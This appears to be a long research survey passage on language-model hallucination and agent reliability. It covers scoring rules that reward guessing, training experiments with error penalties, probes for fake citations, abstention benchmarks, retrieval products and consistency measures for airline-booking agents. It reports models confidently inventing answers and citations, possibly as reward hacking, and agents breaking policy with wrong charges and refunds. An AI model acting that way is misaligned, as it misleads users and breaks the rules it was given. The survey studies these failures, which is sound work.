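Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so "nine in ten" is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Binary grading also does more harm in some of the nine than in others. IFEval includes instructions such as writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas. A model that declines has not done the work, so a zero seems fair. SWE-bench is a better example of the problem, because a programmer would much rather be told "I couldn't fix this" than receive a broken repair, yet both get the same score.

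### Telling the model the penalty

Asking a model to be careful is not enough to stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. "If you know" leaves open how sure the model has to be, so Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the scoring rule and the required confidence with each question. For example, the model might be told that an error loses 3 points and that it should therefore answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

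They want the instructions to state the penalty for wrong answers because a hidden penalty forces a compromise. A model suited to a penalty of 1 will answer too often when the penalty is 9, and it can't adjust if the instructions don't say which applies. If they do, one model can do best at every level by changing when it answers. Testers can then check whether it adjusts by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

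For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the notes published with their code, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each question alone and with an open rubric, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They needed to collect the answers to the questions without a rubric only once, because they could rescore them at each penalty. An older model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

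They also tested a simple remedy for guessing. A program asks the model the same question twice and returns "I don't know" if the answers differ. This would have caught DeepSeek's three birthdays, though it can't catch a falsehood that a model repeats every time.

A check of this kind can only remove answers, not correct them, so it can lower plain accuracy but not raise it. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and the check replaces 10 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones with "I don't know". Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, but if each wrong answer loses a point, the score rises from 40 points to 50. A team judged by accuracy alone therefore has no reason to build such a check.

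At penalties of 3 and 9, the four models were overconfident. They answered too many questions on which their real chance of being right was below the 75% or 90% that the rule required. A clear scoring rule therefore isn't enough, because a model also has to estimate its own chances accurately. The experiment doesn't show why the models failed to do this. Developers may never have trained them to do it because no important test required it, or the models may be unable to do it reliably. The next section covers the evidence on whether models can learn it.

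Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't add that a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a right answer would do good. A model could therefore score well when the penalty is stated and still guess in ordinary conversation when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally match an error's likely harm, but that this harm varies too much between tasks and users for that to be practical.

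*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before they answer, takes the opposite approach. It deducts 4 points for an error, which implies a confidence threshold of 80%, but doesn't tell the products about the penalty. This measures how each product behaves as sold, though the tester and the seller may disagree about what threshold is sensible. Both kinds of test seem useful, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

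The three-way scoring is also crude. It deducts the same amount for a wrong birthday as for a wrong drug dose, and it has no category for a reply that hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy", but consider it better than scoring answers only as right or wrong.

### From the score to the model

This shows that a model that guesses will score better, but not that models guess because of the scores. A score can change a model only if somebody acts on it. In the OpenAI post, Kalai and colleagues write that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations" and that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

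Ravikumar distinguishes three ways a score can matter. Developers can use it as a reward in training, or to choose which version to release. Whoever turns the model into a product also has to decide how much a wrong answer matters to its users. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Hallucination tends to be worse after post-training in at least one respect, the invention of citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

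That looks like the effect of a reward for seeming well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted before collecting the data that invention would increase most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may also just have learned to follow instructions, and so supplied citations when asked. Naboulsi observes that Kalai and colleagues don't separate what a model is unable to do from what it has an incentive to do, and concludes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

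Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on short factual questions in *TruthRL*. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, changing only the reward. One version received the same reward for an abstention as for an error. The other received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is the scoring rule with L = 1. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

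| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Error penalty of 1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Error penalty of 1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Binary rewards almost eliminated abstention, while the penalty for errors increased it several times over. The difference comes from the training method, which samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under a binary reward, errors and abstentions score the same, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions fall below the average and become less likely. A binary reward therefore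 never reinforces abstention. With the penalty, an abstention scores above an error, so the model learns to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, repeated the binary half of this experiment on real search queries, and abstention again fell to zero. The effect on errors varied by model. Qwen had abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training, and its error rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama had abstained on only 6%, and training taught it so many more correct answers that its error rate fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. So a binary reward does not always produce more false answers, but it does lead models to give a false answer, rather than abstain, on nearly every question they fail to get right. Gao and colleagues also found that a fixed penalty can make models abstain too often, and some abstained on every question.

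These are the best experiments on the causal question, and they show that training a model directly on a binary score makes it always guess. They do not show how much this happens at the leading companies, because both models are far smaller than commercial ones and their reward was based almost entirely on the score. OpenAI says it combines several signals.

Training on one benchmark may also affect behaviour elsewhere. Ravikumar cites Yin and colleagues (2026), who trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that they became more likely to try to use software tools they didn't have, even though the training involved no tools. Ravikumar's explanation is that the models had learned always to produce an answer. But Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they prompted a model to reason at length without any new training, so the training reward can't be the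 whole cause.

Human ratings can also reward guessing. Many companies train models on them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A reward model, a program that learns to predict these ratings and then scores answers during training, picks up the same preference. An assistant could therefore learn to bluff even if every benchmark deducted points for errors.

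**Choosing a release.** The argument that accuracy scores influence which model a company releases relies almost entirely on inference. Kalai and colleagues show that companies advertise with these scores. Google's summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which all use binary grading. A company that publishes such scores presumably also looks at them when comparing candidate versions, but the preprint names no case of a developer rejecting a more cautious model because it scored lower. The two cases described so far count against the argument. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy, and the company's account of the flattering GPT-4o puts more weight on users' reactions than on any leaderboard.

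The pressure may act earlier and less visibly, when engineers decide which of many small changes to keep. The two-answer check would fail at that stage in any team that looked only at accuracy. Outsiders can't observe those decisions, so this version of the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

Leaderboards have the least influence over product decisions made after a model is finished. The harm a wrong answer does depends on who is using the product, and the company selling it can estimate that harm better than the maker of a general benchmark can. Ravikumar supports changing the benchmarks but says the change would not affect these decisions. For example, a company selling an assistant to clinics could add a two-answer check, accept that the assistant will answer fewer questions, and never report the result to a leaderboard.

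## Can models learn to say they do not know?

An error penalty helps only if a model can identify, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Otherwise it will be as likely to withhold right answers as wrong ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer can't identify its likely errors, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. This is a serious objection to the view that better incentives would reduce hallucination, and unlike the proof about birthdays, it applies to finished assistants as well as base models.

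### The argument that a transformer cannot detect its own ignorance

Ackermann and Emanuilov point out that the probabilities a transformer gives to possible next words reflect how common similar text was in training, not whether a statement is true. A popular misconception can therefore get a high probability, and a little-known fact can get a low one.

Where the training text is sparse, the network has only a weak indication of what should come next. They argue that this indication looks the same whether a fact is missing, the sources contradict each other or the subject is rare. A person asked about a scholar they have never heard of notices that they don't know, but the transformer has no separate signal for missing information, so it invents a biography.

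They expect a trained model to say "I don't know" only when a question resembles questions that were answered that way in training. On this view, a model that has learned to say it doesn't know strangers' birthdays might still make up what PGGB stands for, because the two questions look different.

Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the Licensing Oracle, their program for checking a model's answers against a database, let no false answers through. The database lists which things exist and how they are related, so the program can detect a missing entry directly. The results for rivers and philosophers differed by less than 2%. Without the program, the model still gave false answers, even after prompting or further training had given it the option to abstain. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination.

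The experiment shows that an outside check is enough to stop false answers to these questions, but it leaves open whether training could greatly reduce them too.

A model can abstain at the right moments even if Ackermann and Emanuilov are also right that a transformer has nothing like a belief about what it knows. The model needs only some measurable quantity that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and researchers can test whether such a quantity exists.

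### Signals inside the network

As part of the study of fake citations, Naboulsi looked inside Tülu 3 8B, a small, openly available model, for a signal that separates fake citations from real ones. While the model writes a citation, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers. Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two kinds of citation apart using only the numbers from one middle layer. The probe learned from 2,294 citations, and Naboulsi tested it on 2,293 others from different questions.

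Given a random pair of one fake and one real citation, the probe gave the fake one a higher suspicion score 88.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar probe for question difficulty scored only 52.2%, so the first probe was not just picking out hard questions.

This contradicts the claim that invention leaves no detectable trace inside the network. Another result from the same experiment gives Ackermann and Emanuilov some support. Naboulsi trained a second probe on about 4,000 true and false statements of general knowledge. It scored 94.7% at telling other such statements apart, but 43.4% on citations, which is no better than chance. So this network seems to contain a sign of fake citations, but Naboulsi found no sign of falsehood that carries over from one kind of statement to another. If other models are similar, developers would have to use many kinds of question to train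 them to abstain.

The probe also needed thousands of citations already labelled real or fake, which fits Karbasi and colleagues' result that a detector needs examples of errors. Naboulsi tested the probe on a compressed copy of one small model, and warns that the result does not show that the model "knows" a citation is fake.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Customers of AI companies usually can't inspect a model's internal numbers, but they can ask the model how confident it is. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. The model first lists the pieces of information it needs to answer a question, then gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. It answers if the average score is at least 0.9 and otherwise abstains.

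Şenol compared this with ordinary step-by-step prompting, which required an answer every time. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In a smaller test, Şenol asked five of the models 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Questions | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Step by step | 86.9% | 13.1% | 0% |
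| | Confidence check | 78.7% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary facts | Step by step | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| | Confidence check | 55.6% | 27.4% | 17.0% |

Every model gave fewer wrong answers on both tests, so stated confidence carries some information. It doesn't carry much on the misconceptions. About 31% of the abstentions there were on questions that the model got wrong when it had to answer, compared with about 13% if the models had abstained at random. The other 69% withheld an answer that was right under ordinary prompting.

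Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error and how often the model would have been wrong. On the misconceptions, the check gave up about 8 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid about 4 wrong ones, so it raises the score only if the penalty is more than about 2 points per error. On the ordinary questions, it gave up 3 correct answers to avoid 14 wrong ones, so a penalty of a quarter of a point is enough.

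The confidence scores are also coarse. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 changed almost nothing, because few scores fell between those values. Şenol did not test a plain instruction to abstain when unsure, so some of the improvement may come just from allowing the models to abstain.

### Training that teaches selection

Prompting uses whatever ability a model already has to say it does not know. Training can improve that ability, as the TruthRL experiment by Wei, Yang and colleagues shows. Training with an error penalty made their two small models abstain far more often, but that alone does not answer Ackermann and Emanuilov, who would expect the models to abstain on the wrong questions. The better test is how often the models were right when they did answer.

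| Model | Training | Questions answered | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No extra training | 85% | 38% |
| | Error penalty of 1 | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No extra training | 84% | 27% |
| | Error penalty of 1 | 32% | 59% |

The last column rose by 22 percentage points for Llama and 32 for Qwen. It would have stayed about the same if the models had learned only to abstain more often, so both learned to abstain mainly on questions they would have got wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer has no basis for deciding when to abstain.

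But the models were still wrong in about four of every ten answers they gave. Llama also answered 6 fewer questions per 100 correctly, and Qwen 10 fewer, than the versions trained on a binary reward, which always guess. Some of the lost correct answers were lucky guesses, but a user who can easily check an answer might still have wanted them.

### Fake citations: ignorance or incentive?

If models can learn to say they do not know, they may invent things because their training encouraged it, not only because they lack the facts. Naboulsi designed the citation study to separate the two explanations.

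The 900 questions fall into three equal groups. Questions in the first group have well-known sources that a good model should be able to cite. Those in the second have real but rarely cited sources, which a model has probably not memorised. The third group asks about works that do not exist. A model that invents citations only because it lacks knowledge should behave similarly on the obscure and nonexistent works, since it can't cite either correctly. Naboulsi expected the steepest increase on the obscure works if rewards were responsible.

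Instead, invention rose steeply in all three groups, and no faster for the obscure works than for the well-known ones. Adding three more models didn't change this conclusion. The test therefore didn't show which explanation was right, and Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause fake citations is "possibly, but not proven".

Changing only the prompt gave clearer evidence. About 34% of responses from post-trained models contained a fake citation when the question was neutral, and about 74% did when the prompt asked for at least two citations. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning citations, about 45% did, so length explains only part of the increase. The models had learned the same facts in every case, so ignorance alone can't explain the difference, though instruction-following could.

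The models could also withhold citations. When the prompt added that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of all responses containing any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

The timing of the increase fits poorly with a simple version of the incentive view. Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, when models learn to imitate example answers, before any rewards are used. After that stage, the odds of a fake citation were about 10 times those of the base model. After the later stages, which use preferences and rewards, they were about 17 times those of the base model. If incentives are responsible, they acted largely through the people who chose or wrote the examples.

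The study also understates base models' tendency to invent citations. Only 5% of responses from one base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its finished version, so it had little opportunity to invent any. The exact rates are uncertain too, because Naboulsi's automatic checker was right about 72% of the time on a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, weighted to represent the whole set.

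Naboulsi also built a program that crudely imitated a human rater, scoring responses by how well sourced they looked without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained model's response higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because the response had more citations. Raters who count sources without looking them up would therefore reward invented ones, but the study doesn't establish how often real raters do this.

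### How often leading models abstain

The training experiments used small models. The best public evidence on commercial models comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is an error penalty of 1.

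Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2. Its hallucination rate is 80%, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of the 10 questions it did not get right. Another model gets 20 right and 24 wrong and abstains on 56, for a rate of 30%. The second model has a much lower rate but gives three times as many wrong answers. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly.

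The table does this for four leading models. The hallucination rates for the Gemini models and the scores for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The remaining figures are calculated from these.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
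|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | less than 79% | at least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% | at most about 66% | about 1–4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | at most about 66% | about 1–4% |

Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly, so it answers about 12% wrongly. Of the 21% it doesn't get right, it therefore answers about 57% wrongly. This is its hallucination rate, which could be between 51% and 63% because the scores are rounded. The limits in GPT-6.2 Astra's row follow from its being second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can score higher than 64. Since the Gemini models have a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy can be at most about 66%.

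When Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models don't produce the right answer, they usually give a wrong one. Google's models give a wrong answer in about one in 25 such cases. Google achieved this low rate with a strong model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on both AA-Omniscience and the company's overall index in October, before Fable 5.2 came out in November.

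This gap is difficult to explain if hallucination follows from the transformer design alone. If all four models are transformers, the design permits rates near both 60% and 4%. Ackermann and Emanuilov could fairly reply that 4% is not zero. But a developer who sells a model with a much higher rate can't blame the architecture for the difference, and a claimant's lawyer might argue this in court.

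The scores do not show how Google achieved this. When Google released Argon in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to "lower hallucinations", but Google may have changed the training examples, the rewards or something else.

Comparisons with older scores need care, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because that rate doesn't count correct answers. So the revision alone can't explain a large fall in a model's hallucination rate.

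Even so, the best models have improved. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, on a harder set of questions.

### What abstention costs

Here too, caution may reduce the number of correct answers. Fable 5.2 correctly answers at least 13 more questions out of every 100 than either Gemini model. Some of that gap may come from knowledge the Gemini models lack, and some from questions they could have answered correctly but declined. The published scores do not separate the two.

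Which model is better for a user again depends on how serious an error would be. If Carbon were right on 60% of questions, it would be wrong on 1.6%. It would score higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty for an error exceeded about 1.8 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 65%. A novelist looking for period detail might prefer Fable 5.2, and a pharmacist might prefer Carbon.

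A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining so often that it is useless. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. A model of that size can't store many facts, so its low rate must come mostly from abstaining. If it answered 10 of 100 questions correctly, for instance, it would get about 7 wrong and abstain on the other 83.

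Artificial Analysis' overall index slightly rewards models for saying they do not know. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would get the full 5% and nothing else, so a hallucination rate is informative only alongside an accuracy score.

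### When the documents do not contain the answer

Many businesses buy retrieval products, which look up documents first, instead of relying on what a model has memorised. They expect these products to answer from the documents or say that they can't.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* tested whether three such products do this. Its three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and gave each product the whole collection. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. They left these gaps in place and used the 18 questions to test whether each product would abstain. They asked every question three times, so each product had 54 such trials.

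| Product | Correct, of all questions | Abstained, of all questions | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Google's product had the highest accuracy and almost never abstained. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the product that most often answered questions the documents could not answer.

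Google's product answered 53 questions whose answers were not in the documents. It got 33 of them right, because the underlying model had learned the facts in training. A model can't have memorised a firm's private contracts, though, so the CustomGPT.ai researchers expect that it would invent answers if the contracts it was given lacked them. They did not test this.

The products differed mainly in how they responded when a search found little. CustomGPT.ai's product usually abstained when its search returned nothing. Google's search nearly always returned something, and the product answered from it. The researchers had told the Google and OpenAI products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but the instruction alone was not enough. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained most, although it never received that instruction.

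The study's 18 questions are too few to rank OpenAI against CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between Google and the other two is far too large to be chance. The study also provides little evidence about Google's newer models. Google's product ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Argon, which came out the following month, had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The two tests differ, but the contrast suggests that the tendency to abstain can vary considerably between one company's models.

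### Checks outside the model

Retrieval reduced errors far more than any of the prompting or training methods. In the CustomGPT.ai study, GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers to about 56% of the questions without documents, while the three products with documents were wrong on 2% to 3%.

The conditions were unusually favourable, since the collection contained the answer to 982 of the 1,000 questions. In practice a search often finds the wrong document or none. Naboulsi cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still made up information between 17% and 33% of the time. Retrieval also doesn't remove the need to abstain. In nearly all the remaining errors by the Google and CustomGPT.ai products, the search had found related documents that did not settle the question, and the model answered anyway.

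Proof checkers such as Lean are a stricter outside check. They test whether every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. If any step fails, they reject the proof, however convincing the text around it. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without any of them reaching the final result.

A system can be more reliable than the model it contains. When Claude Fable 5.2 fails to answer a factual question correctly, more than half the time it has guessed wrongly instead of saying that it doesn't know. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release, the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a computer can check it, and the check doesn't depend on how often the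 model was wrong along the way.

The guarantee covers only what the checker tests. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Most questions also have no such checker. No program can work out from logic alone what PGGB stands for, and a database can confirm it only if somebody has entered it.

Outside checks also take time and cost money. In the CustomGPT.ai study, the model without documents typically replied in 3 seconds for about a twentieth of a cent. The retrieval products took 7 to 12 seconds and cost from a fifth of a cent to 10 cents a question. A company may reasonably decide that a chatbot for film trivia doesn't need outside checks.

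Ackermann and Emanuilov write that systems for medicine, law and government must include formal validation, so developers can't use their argument to excuse selling an unchecked model in those fields. If a transformer can't detect its own ignorance, a developer who knows this has more reason to add a check or keep the model out of such work.

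## Why do AI agents fail at tasks they can do?

AI agents also fail at tasks they have completed before. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, and approves it three times but refuses it twice. The agent had all the facts it needed each time, so missing information can't explain the inconsistency.

### What an average success rate hides

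Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. In five attempts, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding every time. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect in a demonstration where one success is enough and disappoint a customer who needs every run to work. To have a 90% chance of succeeding all five times, it would have to succeed on about 98% of single attempts.

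The 59% applies only if the failures are random. An agent that always fails the same one task in ten also averages 90%, but it succeeds at the other nine every time.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of agent with a score called outcome consistency. They run a task several times, call the share of successful runs p, and calculate

(2p − 1)²

If every run succeeds, p is 1 and the score is 1. If four of five succeed, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. If half succeed, the score is 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because its owner knows what to expect. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

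The first version of the study, from February 2026, mistakenly gave a consistency score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard where the researchers publish their results. The researchers corrected the formula for the version they presented at the ICML conference, so consistency scores from the two versions can't be compared.

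### Twelve measures

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study, grouped under the four parts of reliability.

| Part | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
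| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | Share that remains when data formats and field names change |
| | Wording | Share that remains when the request is rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
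| | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average.

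The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The study used only the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

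The protocol calls for five runs of each task, then more under altered conditions. A language model rewrote each request in five ways, using the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users make. Test software changed formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the agent's record for broken rules.

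### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination improved little. The table shows this for three of the models. It combines Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* with the dashboard's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

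| Benchmark | Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| | Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GAIA | Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| | Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
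| | Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| | Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| | Compliance | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

**Consistency.** The τ-bench percentages in the table fit three runs of each task, not five (62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5%). If there were three runs, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results, succeeding on some runs and failing on others, on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. Accuracy almost quadrupled over the same period. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 means that it had mixed results on between 41% and 63% of the questions.

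The consistency score is a poor guide to progress when a model starts out very weak. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.84 on GAIA mainly because it almost always fails. If a model went from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score would fall from 1 to 0, although it had become more useful. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is better evidence, since accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled and consistency barely changed.

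Across the 15 models, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but to take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs differ more.

**Robustness.** Rephrasing a request caused more trouble than failing tools did. On GAIA, the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when the wording changed. Most scored close to 1 when tools failed, but that test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools.

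**Predictability.** Better calibration is partly a by-product of better accuracy. An agent that claimed to be 88% sure of every τ-bench task would score 0.33 for calibration at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy, 0.72 at GPT-5.2's and 0.92 at GPT-5.5's. The models' real scores are almost the same as these, so they may have become better calibrated on τ-bench just by succeeding more often. GAIA provides better evidence of a real change. GPT-5.2 was right only a third of the time on GAIA and still scored 0.81, which it could not have done by claiming 88% confidence on every task.

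Discrimination matters more to someone deciding which of an agent's results to check. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench but slightly lower on GAIA, and across all the models the researchers found no clear improvement on GAIA.

**Safety.** Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 6%. GPT-5.5's violations were almost as serious, with an average severity of 0.60 compared with 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku, on a scale where the worst kind counts as 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation among all the models.

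### When the test is at fault

Some apparent unreliability came from the tests. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that the 24 τ-bench tasks the study left out had faults such as wrong answer keys, travel dates in the past, and answers that required cancelling a flight against the airline's policy.

On the dashboard, GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting had an accuracy of 51.6% in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which covers all 50 tasks, and 67.7% in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which excludes the faulty ones. Its calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and its safety score from 0.94 to 0.95. An agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Across the models, removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety almost everywhere but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.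 Bad answer keys therefore can't be the main reason agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

The software around a model can also make it fail. In an earlier version of the researchers' GAIA set-up, agents failed every task that came with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Agents could also find some of the answers in a file or on public websites, which made them look better than they were. The researchers fixed both problems before publishing the final results.

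### Why the same request gets different results

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical replies. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but results still varied. Users can't change the setting on reasoning models, so some of the variation in those models may have come from this randomness.

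Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) investigates why replies vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. According to a passage Willison quotes from the post, the main cause of the variation is that the load on the server keeps changing. So a customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service.

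A company sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, according to a summary in *The Unseen Variable*. After its engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

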